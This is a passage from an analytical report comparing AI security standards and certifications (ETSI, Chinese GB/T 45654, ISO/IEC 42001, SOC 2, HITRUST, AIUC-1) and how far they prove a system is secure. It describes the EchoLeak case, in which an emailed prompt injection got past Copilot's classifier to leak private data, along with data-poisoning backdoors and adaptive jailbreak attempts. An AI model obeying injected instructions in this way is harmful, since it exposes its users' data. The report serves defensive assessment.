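EN 304 223 does not seem to have received such a reference. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The Commission has cited a different standard, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the legal effect of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard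 for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

CEN and CENELEC, the two other European standards organisations, had announced a standard's approval earlier in the year under the headline *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). EN 304 223 was already several months old by then, so they evidently did not count it as a standard under the Act. ETSI says a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act, and describes EN 304 223 as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a British listing from May, shows that EN 18282, another standard on this subject, was then still a draft.

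A supplier can still offer its work under EN 304 223 as evidence that it took security seriously. But it has to explain how that work satisfies each of the Act's requirements, because authorities don't have to presume that it does.

### China's pass marks

GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document with the same English title that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in February 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard.

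The Chinese word *ānquán* in the title can mean either safety or security. The drafters' English title uses "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) generally chose "safety", because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks.

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information. Prompt injection is not on the list,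 although a successful injection could cause several of the listed harms, such as disclosing personal information.

The Standardization Administration of China attaches these numbers to its tests:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
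| Answers to questions designed to elicit the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by automatic methods | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The provider draws the third test from a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. The provider should update it every month. The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

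The main text requires the 90% pass mark and bars providers from collecting data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. The other pass marks in the table and all the sample sizes were requirements in TC260-003, but the newer text puts them in an appendix labelled "for Reference". This makes the newer text less strict in form, although a provider that misses one of these pass marks is still non-compliant under the appendix.

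A numerical threshold makes results easier to check, but passing this one is weak evidence of security. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and pass. Because of random variation, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would also reach the required 90% on a sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

Percentages are especially unsuitable for detecting poisoned data. If the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model were of about average length, a random sample of 4,000 documents from its training text would have less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. The automatic check of a tenth of the data would probably include about 25, but it screens for prohibited content, and the poisoned documents contained gibberish. Even if the check flagged all 25, they would not visibly change the score, which only needs to reach 98%.

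The Chinese standard addresses attacks directly in a few places. It requires providers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection and other malicious attacks, and separate the training environment from the one where the model runs. None of these provisions has a pass mark. For backdoors and injection, the reference method is to check that the provider has a technical plan, a monitoring system and records of its work.

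### Government filing and the update clause

GB/T 45654 is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the government's system for filing and registering them. TC260 described the connection more fully in a 2024 document. A provider that files its service should first assess it against that document and submit the assessment report. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency.

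At least three people must sign an in-house report: the organisation's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The report must give a separate result for each provision, with supporting material. A provider that has not met a provision can describe another measure with the same effect, and the report's overall conclusion can be that the service meets the requirements only in part.

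An in-house report of this kind is still a first-party statement, but named individuals sign it and the authorities receive it. A European company that claims to follow EN 304 223 need not submit evidence to anyone. CSET considers it unclear whether the Chinese authorities can enforce the stricter measures in the Chinese standard, given that Chinese AI companies compete intensely and release new models quickly.

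The Chinese standard is stricter than the European one about updates. GB/T 45654 requires providers to set up a procedure for reassessing safety in-house after "important model updates and upgrades". The reference method includes checking for a record of an assessment after each important update. ETSI's nearest equivalent, provision 5.4.1-2, is a recommendation. But the Chinese standard does not define "important", so the provider decides when the duty applies. A provider might reasonably regard compressing a model as routine, even though Kadadekar found drops in refusals after compression.

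### The four changes under each standard

If the bank fine-tuned its model on past customer conversations, ETSI would require it to check and sanitise the data, and to do so again whenever it revised the model in response to user feedback. The bank would also have to train the model in a dedicated environment. Any requirement to test the new weights would depend on whether the fine-tuned model counted as a release or an update.

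The Chinese standard counts fine-tuning data as training data, so the bank would have to filter all the conversations before using them. It would also have to give customers a convenient way to keep their conversations out of training. If the bank considered the fine-tuning important, it would have to repeat the safety assessment. The reference question bank covers every language the service supports, which would help catch a loss of safety that affects only one language. An ordinary drop in refusals would probably show up in the results, but a backdoor might not, because the questions would not contain the trigger.

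EN 304 223 would impose its firmest requirements if the supplier replaced the underlying model. The bank would have to re-run evaluations on the new model and tell its customers before the update. ETSI requires developers to notify operators of security updates, but for other model changes it only recommends that they help operators respond, for example by offering preview access or an API with numbered versions. A supplier could therefore meet all its own requirements without telling the bank about the replacement, and the bank would then be unable to meet its requirements.

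In China, the bank would be the service provider and would find it hard to argue that a new underlying model was not an important update. TC260-003 also allowed a third-party foundation model only if its maker had filed it with the authorities. GB/T 45654 no longer contains that clause, but regulators may still require the filing.

ETSI's provisions are most useful when the bank connects the assistant to email or to the payment system. The bank would have to give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of each. It would also have to update its threat model whenever a new setting or configuration option is introduced. Doing this properly should reveal that outsiders could now send the assistant instructions by email. But the standard does not explicitly require the bank to test the expanded assistant by attacking it, since the compulsory test comes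 before deployment.

The Chinese duty to reassess concerns updates to the model, so it would probably not apply to a new tool. The bank would still have to monitor inputs for injection attacks. Repeating the content tests would add little, because the assistant might transfer money on an attacker's instructions without producing any prohibited text.

If the bank redeployed the assistant to help staff assess loan applications, ETSI would require the bank to ensure that the new use suited the sensitivity of the training data. The bank would presumably have to test the assistant again before deployment, although ETSI does not discuss moving an existing system to a new use. GB/T 45654 might no longer apply, because it defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. If so, the bank would no longer have to meet the pass marks that applied when the assistant answered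 questions about fees, even though the assistant would now influence who receives a loan.

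## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certified Microsoft 365 Copilot

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate always involves an outside assessor, which neither EN 304 223 nor GB/T 45654 requires. But the assessor examines the organisation, and looks at its AI systems mainly to see how it manages them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes such a system as the elements of an organisation that establish its policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. At the bank, these might include an AI policy, a committee that approves new uses, a register of AI systems and a method of rating risks. The standard also applies to organisations that only use AI, so the bank could obtain a certificate without ever having trained a model.

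### How the audits work

Before the audit, the organisation chooses the scope, assesses the risks of its AI systems and selects controls to reduce them. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as impact assessments, data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. The organisation does not have to adopt them all. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or leaving out each control in the annex. Customers may want to ask for this statement, because the certificate alone does not show which controls the organisation left out.

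The controls leave most technical decisions to the organisation. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but Annex A does not list attacks to try or set a pass mark. The bank that accepted a one-in-ten success rate for prompt injections could therefore satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor too, if its own risk criteria allowed that rate.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the organisation's documents, check the scope and decide whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and inspect records to find out whether the organisation does what its documents describe. They record each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. The certification body cannot issue a certificate until the organisation has corrected any major nonconformities and produced an acceptable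 plan for the minor ones.

Auditors look at samples, so they can miss problems. Suppose the bank had 200 risk assessments on file, ten of them seriously deficient, and an auditor read ten at random. The auditor would miss all the deficient ones about 59% of the time. Auditors usually choose their samples by judgement and concentrate on what looks risky, which should make them more likely to find deficiencies, but a finding of no nonconformities still applies only to what they examined.

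A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors must know about the technology, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. Microsoft and others were certified before the final version was published in July 2025.

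### How it differs from ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the older and better-known standard for managing information security. ISOPlanner's *ISO 42001 explained*, a blog post from a compliance vendor, says it and ISO/IEC 42001 have the "same logic, same audit rhythm". Both require a risk assessment, a statement of applicability and regular audits.

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in the risks they cover. ISO/IEC 27001 is about keeping information confidential, accurate and available, and its annex has 93 controls, including some on access rights, malware and technical vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how AI systems affect people, such as by unfairly refusing someone a loan. Security is only one of the objectives an organisation might set under ISO/IEC 42001.

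A customer worried about attackers may therefore learn more about a supplier's servers and networks from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Microsoft, for example, has an accredited body audit its Azure cloud against that standard every year. But ISO/IEC 27001 has no control specifically for prompt injection, so a supplier could hold both certificates even if neither auditor had tried to inject a prompt.

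### What Microsoft had certified

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software that can draw on a customer's emails, documents and chats to answer questions. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the certification of Copilot and the related Copilot Chat on 25 March 2025. Mastermind, a certification body accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued the certificate.

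According to Bell, the certificate confirms that a third party validated how Microsoft applies a framework and capabilities to manage the risks and opportunities of developing, deploying and operating the two services. The auditors examined Microsoft's management of those services, although the headline names a product. Microsoft announced a separate certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, so customers have to check whether a certification covers each service they use, even when the products have similar names.

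The consulting firm EY had also assessed Copilot against the standard, in a project that Microsoft describes as evaluating and enhancing its practices. EY was advising Microsoft, so only Mastermind's audit counts as a third-party assessment.

Microsoft's certificate does not certify customers' own use of Copilot. Microsoft says customers that need such certification can use its certificate in their assessment, but must hire an assessor to evaluate their own controls and implementation. The certificate and audit report are available on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal.

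### The EchoLeak flaw

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in the certified service. Aim Security, which found the flaw, named it EchoLeak. It allowed a form of prompt injection in which an outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot, and Copilot could then follow them and pass private data to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that a single email was enough and that the attack evaded a classifier Microsoft used to detect injected prompts.

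Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and content stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, among the data at risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a lower score from the US National Vulnerability Database, 7.5, which is rated high. The lower score is still based on an easy attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the victim. It reflects a high impact on confidentiality but none on the integrity or availability of data.

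Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious exploitation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation in an entry dated 14 June 2025 in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record. These reports are reassuring but do not prove that nobody used the flaw, particularly as a victim would have had nothing to click on or notice.

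The GCVE record does not name an affected version of Copilot. Commvault's Common Criteria certificate applied to one numbered release, so a customer could tell whether a flaw was in the certified version. Copilot customers, by contrast, use whichever version Microsoft is running at the time.

The dates overlap with those of the certificate:

| Date | Certificate | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Not yet announced | Aim's researchers report it to Microsoft |
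| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces certification | Reported but not yet fixed |
| May 2025 | In force | Microsoft applies fixes on its servers |
| 11 June 2025 | In force | Microsoft publishes the vulnerability |
| March 2026 | Second audit finds no nonconformities | Fixed about ten months earlier |

The January date comes from Willison (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Microsoft therefore announced the certification after receiving a report of a critical flaw in the certified service and before it had finished fixing the flaw.

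### Whether the flaw contradicts the certificate

A vulnerability in Copilot does not formally contradict the ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Mastermind certified that Microsoft's management system met the standard's requirements, and the standard does not require an organisation's products to be free of vulnerabilities. An open vulnerability report would not have prevented certification if Microsoft was dealing with it under its own procedures.

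Microsoft's defenders can even cite EchoLeak as evidence that the management system worked. All complex software has flaws, and a management system exists to make sure that someone receives reports of them, judges how serious they are and fixes them. Microsoft received this report, fixed the flaw before publishing it, and told customers even though they had nothing to install. A company without such a system might have ignored the researchers.

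This defence has some merit, but outsiders found the flaw, and Microsoft took about four months to fix it. Willison also describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so a good risk assessment should have covered it. Microsoft had evidently considered prompt injection, since it had built a classifier to detect it. But the classifier failed to stop this attack, and an audit of the management system is poorly suited to measure how well a classifier works. An auditor can confirm that Microsoft identified the risk, chose a control and tested it without learning that a carefully written email would get past it.

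The defence also limits what the certificate can prove. If a critical flaw that exposes customers' documents is compatible with certification, a customer cannot infer from the certificate that no such flaw exists. Evidence of bad management would contradict the certificate, for example if Microsoft had never assessed the risk of prompt injection or had left the report unanswered. The published dates show nothing of that kind.

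Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reported that the second audit produced no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. That result does not settle the matter either, because the auditors may have examined how Microsoft handled EchoLeak and approved, or their sample may not have included it. Customers would need the audit report to find out, and even that might not list every record the auditors read.

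### LiteLLM's compliance reports

EchoLeak was a product flaw. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM are a harder test of this kind of assurance because they exploited weaknesses in how a company managed its credentials and software releases, which auditors are supposed to examine.

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that lets an application use models from many suppliers through one interface. The bank might use one so that it could change models without rewriting its assistant. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, where they stayed available for about 40 minutes. According to TechInformed, they were designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM traced the breach to a compromised security scanner in the automated process that built its releases.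 LiteLLM had not restricted the process to a specific version of the scanner, and it kept release credentials where the scanner could expose them. The breach did not affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a packaged copy of the software.

At the time, LiteLLM's website described the company as certified under ISO/IEC 27001 and "SOC-2 Type 2". SOC 2 is a type of report, defined by the American accountants' institute AICPA, on controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Companies often call it a certification, but the result is an independent accountant's opinion on the company's description of its system and controls. (This is an auditor's opinion and has nothing to do with a lawyer's.)

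A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions. This makes it stronger evidence, and a customer can learn more from its list of exceptions than from a certificate that gives only the final result. When LLM Gateway, another company in the same business, announced its own type 2 report, it stressed that the auditor had examined how its controls worked in practice as well as how they were designed.

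LiteLLM had obtained its earlier certifications through Delve, a startup that sells AI-based compliance software. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that Delve had been accused of misleading customers about their compliance by generating fake data and using auditors who approved reports without proper scrutiny. Delve denies this. Replying to an anonymous post, it said that it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can use their own auditor. It later offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. The accusations do not prove that LiteLLM's own reports were false, and TechCrunch notes that even a sound certification does not automatically keep malware out.

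A company that sells compliance software can help its customer collect evidence, but the dispute shows that the assurance in the report depends on an independent auditor who is willing to reject that evidence. At the end of March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek new certifications using Vanta, a competing compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors.

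### A new report and a second attack

LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced a new report, validated by an independent auditor, on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, attackers published another malicious release, version 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the release reached both PyPI and Docker users.

The company's own account, by Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a mistake in May:

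1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. There the attacker found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token gave access to everything in the account.
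3. The attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens, and redirected the release process to malicious code.
4. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that same week so that it could release fixes faster, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it.

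The malicious release went out at 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM froze it on PyPI about an hour and 45 minutes later and removed the Docker images about an hour after that.

The new SOC 2 report could have been entirely accurate. It appeared before LiteLLM relaxed the release rule, so its auditor could not have tested the relaxed version. The unrevoked key is more troubling, because it had been exposed for more than three months when the report came out. If the period under review included the summer, the auditor could have checked how LiteLLM revoked a sample of exposed keys that did not include this one. The experimental platform might also have been outside the system the report described.

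Jensen and Wang note that the attacker, with the owner's access, could have removed the approval rule anyway. The change to the rule may therefore have made the attack easier to hide without making it possible. Even so, a customer would find such a change very hard to see. The bank could compare models and read release notes without learning that its supplier had weakened an internal approval rule for a week.

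Companies often cover the time since their last SOC 2 period with a "bridge letter", in which management states that its controls have not changed materially. No auditor checks this letter, so the customer has only the company's own statement for the most recent months. In November, LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped harden its software and that fixes were on the way. Such work addresses the software itself, which a SOC 2 report covers only indirectly.

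### The four changes under ISO/IEC 42001

If the bank held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would probably keep the certificate through all four changes to its assistant. Certified organisations must tell their certification body about matters such as new ownership, a different scope or major changes to the management system, but a new model is not by itself a change to the management system. The standard requires the organisation to repeat its risk and impact assessments when significant changes are proposed or occur, but the organisation decides which changes are significant.

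If the bank fine-tuned its model, it would have to follow its own procedures for checking the data and testing the result. The auditors might look at the records up to a year later, if their sample included this system. They could notice that nobody had run the tests, but they would be much less likely to notice that the tests covered only English or that poisoned conversations had planted a backdoor.

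Microsoft has already made the second change, a new underlying model. Neowin notes that Copilot used only OpenAI's models in 2025 but now also offers Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-5 had become the default by the second audit. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy practices of outside model providers before using their models, and business customers can switch those models off. But Franco found large differences between models from the same company, so reviewing a provider does not replace testing each model.

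Microsoft calls the 2026 audit a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the usual three-year certification cycle better. If Collab365 is right, the 2026 audit was shorter than the original, and Microsoft replaced the main model and added a second supplier's models between the two.

Connecting the bank's assistant to incoming email would recreate the conditions for EchoLeak. Willison warns about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The assistant already has access to customers' data, and email could supply the other two. A good risk assessment would catch this before launch, but customers can't tell from the certificate how good the bank's risk assessments are. Microsoft has also extended its certified management system to Copilot Studio,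 its tool for building agents. Collab365 points out that the certification does not cover the permissions customers set or the agents they deploy, and these largely determine what an attacker could reach.

When the bank redeploys the assistant to help assess loan applications, whether the certificate covers the new use depends on how the bank worded its scope. If the scope names only customer service, the certificate does not cover the loan assistant until the certification body agrees to extend it. If the scope is "AI systems used by the bank", the certificate covers the new use immediately, even though no auditor has examined it. The bank would still have to assess how the assistant might affect applicants, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires more on this point than ISO/IEC 27001 does.

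## HITRUST and AIUC-1 certificates for AI systems and agents

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while two newer certifications, from HITRUST and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), cover particular AI systems already in use. HITRUST's assessors check the security controls around the system, and AIUC also attacks the system to see how it responds.

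### What HITRUST examines

HITRUST is an American certification body that publishes its own catalogue of security requirements, the HITRUST CSF. It offers an AI security certification to organisations that deploy AI systems. A job board whose staff paste CVs into another company's chatbot does not qualify, because it has no AI system of its own. A lender qualifies if its software recommends loan decisions, even if a person makes the final decision, so the bank could seek certification for both its customer assistant and the version that helps staff assess loans.

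The certification is an add-on to one of HITRUST's three general security assessments, called e1, i1 and r2, which cover ordinary servers, networks and software. As of version 11.4.0 of the CSF, the add-on has up to 44 requirements. Any AI system must meet 27 of them, even one that follows hand-written rules. Machine-learning systems that make predictions must meet nine more. Generative systems must meet all of these and another five, for a total of 41, plus up to three more if they use confidential data or a confidential model. If the bank fine-tuned its assistant on customers' conversations, all 44 would apply.

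HITRUST divides an AI system into three layers, two of which are in scope. The application layer contains the interface, filters, tools and retrieved data, and the platform layer contains the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The usage layer, which covers how people behave when using the system, is out of scope. The bank does not control its supplier's platform, but it can "inherit" the supplier's results if the supplier has its own HITRUST assessment and takes part in the inheritance programme. Four of the 44 requirements are fully inheritable and 21 are partly inheritable.

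The HITRUST certification covers only security, not AI ethics, privacy or safety. HITRUST describes it as a complement to an assessment under the EU AI Act and warns that its requirements are not exhaustive.

### How HITRUST's assessors score a control

An outside firm approved by HITRUST carries out the assessment. HITRUST's guidance describes evidence at five levels: whether a policy exists, whether there is a procedure for following it, whether the organisation has implemented it, whether anyone measures how well it works, and whether the organisation deals with the problems it finds. Assessors check implementation by sampling where possible.

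The requirement most relevant to this report covers security tests such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The organisation must run these tests before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year. It must then take whatever measures it considers necessary. The bank could not inherit this requirement from its supplier.

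HITRUST suggests that the assessor check compliance by sampling test reports and confirming that the tests took place on time and that the organisation acted on the results. The assessor does not have to attack the system, and the requirement sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. HITRUST also allows some deficiencies, so an organisation can obtain the certificate without fully implementing every requirement, and a buyer should ask which ones it did not fully implement.

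The certificate lasts one year with an e1 or i1 assessment and two years with an r2.

### What AIUC-1 tests

The startup AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. These agents can take actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as answer questions. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory. The others are optional, depending on what the agent does.

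Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, and AIUC itself runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. AIUC describes this division of work in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. Schellman, one of the audit firms, describes the same division.

AIUC-1 calls for outside tests at least every three months on six subjects:

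- adversarial attacks, including prompt injection and jailbreaks
- harmful outputs
- answers outside the agent's intended scope
- other serious risks that the customer has defined
- false statements that the model makes up
- unauthorised use of tools

The testing requirements do not state how many attacks may succeed. Some strong safeguards, including human approval for sensitive actions, are optional. A certified agent at the bank might therefore be able to transfer money without human approval.

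An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, after which the auditors examine all the controls again. AIUC can revise the standard every quarter. In early 2026, for example, it merged a requirement on documenting change approvals into one on accountability. Two certificates issued six months apart may therefore cover different requirements, and AIUC recommends that assurance records name the version of the criteria.

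The tests also serve insurers, who need to estimate how often an agent fails before they can insure it. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars, and argued that AI needs similar testers. AIUC hopes insurers will help create safety tests for AI, as American insurers did for electrical appliances and cars. Insurance can compensate a company after an agent fails, but a policy is weak evidence that the agent is secure, because an insurer can cover a risky agent for a higher premium.

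### Reading the controls and attacking the system

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund. An auditor can confirm that controls exist by checking the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits and the records of past tool calls. A tester can then try to make the agent issue an unauthorised refund to see whether the controls prevent it.

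Which evidence is better depends on the control. Suppose the bank's payment software rejects any transfer above €500 that the assistant requests. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so no prompt can lift it. An auditor who reads that code carefully may learn more than a tester who sends thousands of prompts.

By contrast, the settings of a filter that detects injected prompts don't show which attacks it will miss. Microsoft had such a filter in Copilot, and the EchoLeak attack got past it. For controls of this kind, and for anything that depends on the model refusing a request, only attacks provide direct evidence of how well they work. Sensiba, another audit firm, says AIUC-1 requires auditors to review production code, settings and logs, and then requires the agent to be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

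### When the certified system changes

An organisation that believes it has made a significant change must notify HITRUST, which decides whether the change affects the certificate. HITRUST may then ask for an outside assessor to list the affected requirements. According to an r2 certification letter from HITRUST, posted on IBM's website, the certificate is valid for two years provided that the organisation has no breach it must by law report to the government, makes no significant change that might affect its ability to meet the criteria, and completes an interim assessment on time. If any condition is not met, HITRUST investigates and can revoke the certificate.

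These rules depend on the organisation noticing the change and recognising that it is significant. If the supplier replaced the bank's model, the bank would have to run security tests before deploying the new one. It is less clear whether the bank would have to run them if it connected the assistant to email, because HITRUST requires change control over the tools a model can use, but the testing requirement mentions only new models and infrastructure. The bank might therefore wait up to a year to test the expanded assistant against attacks, unless its own procedures or HITRUST required an earlier test.

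Under AIUC-1, the organisation decides which changes need formal approval and tests those internally before deployment. AIUC's examples include choosing a new model, making material changes to the system prompt, adding or removing safeguards, and other changes that move test performance by 10% in either direction. AIUC runs its own tests every quarter. If the supplier replaced the model the day after a round of tests, customers could be using the new one for almost three months before AIUC tested it.

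AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a broader set of changes should prompt financial institutions to reassess a system. The set includes fine-tuning, new model versions, new tools and new uses, which covers all four of the bank's changes. AIUC prefers a partial reassessment where the institution can show which parts of the system the change did not affect. That is reasonable for a new tool with narrow permissions, but much harder to justify for fine-tuning, since Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data weakened refusals of harmful requests. These recommendations are advice to regulators, and AIUC-1 itself does not require a new outside test after each such change.

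| | HITRUST AI security certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A deployed AI system and the IT that supports it | An identified agent or agents |
| Who attacks the system | The organisation or testers it hires | AIUC |
| Minimum frequency of attack tests | Yearly, and before new models or infrastructure | Quarterly |
| Validity | One or two years | One year |
| After a significant change | The organisation notifies HITRUST | The organisation approves and tests it; AIUC tests in the next round |

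### ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for customer support and sales, holds an AIUC-1 certificate and was the first company to get an insurance policy based on one. According to its announcement, the certification involved 5,835 tests of its agents across 14 kinds of risk and confirmed that the agents were robust enough for businesses to deploy.

The announcement does not give the number of tests the agents failed, the number in each category or the versions tested. It also leaves out the insurance policy's limits and exclusions. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, writes that the process produces a full audit report and pass and fail rates for each category. A buyer can therefore ask for these figures, and should especially ask how many tests were prompt injections and how many of those succeeded.

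The certificate also does not automatically cover every agent that customers build on the platform. ElevenLabs says these agents start with up to 75% of the requirements met, and that customers can then obtain their own certificates. The Italian property platform Immobiliare.it obtained its certificate in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests.

Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, has a similar gap in its public record. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, notes in *Intercom Fin Agent Security Risks* that the methods and pass rates of Fin's AIUC-1 tests are not public. It still cites those tests to support its score of two out of three for Fin's input defences. A buyer who saw both the certificate and the score might think that two assessors had independently reached the same view, but Adversa AI relied partly on the certificate's tests.

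Adversa AI also finds that Fin's default configuration gives it access to private data, exposes it to untrusted messages and lets it send data out, the combination Willison warned about. Certification therefore did not require Intercom to remove this combination.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to inject a prompt into the bank's assistant, and all of them fail. Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt of this kind succeeds. The probability that all 300 fail is

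(1 − *p*)^300.

If *p* were 1%, the chance of all 300 attempts failing would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher *p* would make 300 failures less likely. The chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If none of *n* attempts succeeds, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

An upper limit of 1% is not very reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 test attempts without a success.

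If ElevenLabs' agents had passed all 5,835 tests, the limit for the whole mixture would be about 0.05%. If the tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each would have about 417 tests, and the limit for any one category would be about 0.7%. ElevenLabs has not published the numbers needed to do this calculation properly.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester sent 300 rewordings of the same trick and the assistant had learned to recognise that trick, all 300 would probably fail, and the result would be little evidence of how the assistant handles other tricks.

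The limit applies only to the version tested and to attacks like those in the test. A bank that passed 300 tests every quarter could not count them as 1,200 if it had replaced the model halfway through the year, because the earlier results would describe a model it no longer used.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that real attackers choose their attempts the same way the tester does. But real attackers can study each refusal, reword the message and keep the changes that bring them closer to success. Once a message works, they can send it again.

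Suppose only one in a million possible messages gets past the bank's filter. A tester who tried 300 at random would have a 99.97% chance of finding none that worked. An attacker who found one by trial and error could use it against many customers, and it might work nearly every time. The tester's estimate of the average success rate would be correct, but it would not predict this attacker's success rate.

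Testers can adapt too. If a skilled team spends two weeks trying to break into the assistant and fails, the result shows that people with that skill, time and access did not find a way in, though it does not put an upper limit on the success rate. The Common Criteria evaluators similarly said that Commvault's product resisted an attacker with "basic attack potential". AIUC-1 recommends structured red teaming at least quarterly, but ElevenLabs' total does not show how many of the tests were adaptive.

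Like a Common Criteria certificate, even a good adaptive test becomes weaker evidence as attack methods improve. AIUC's quarterly updates help with this if its testers keep up with attackers.

### Who pays the certifier

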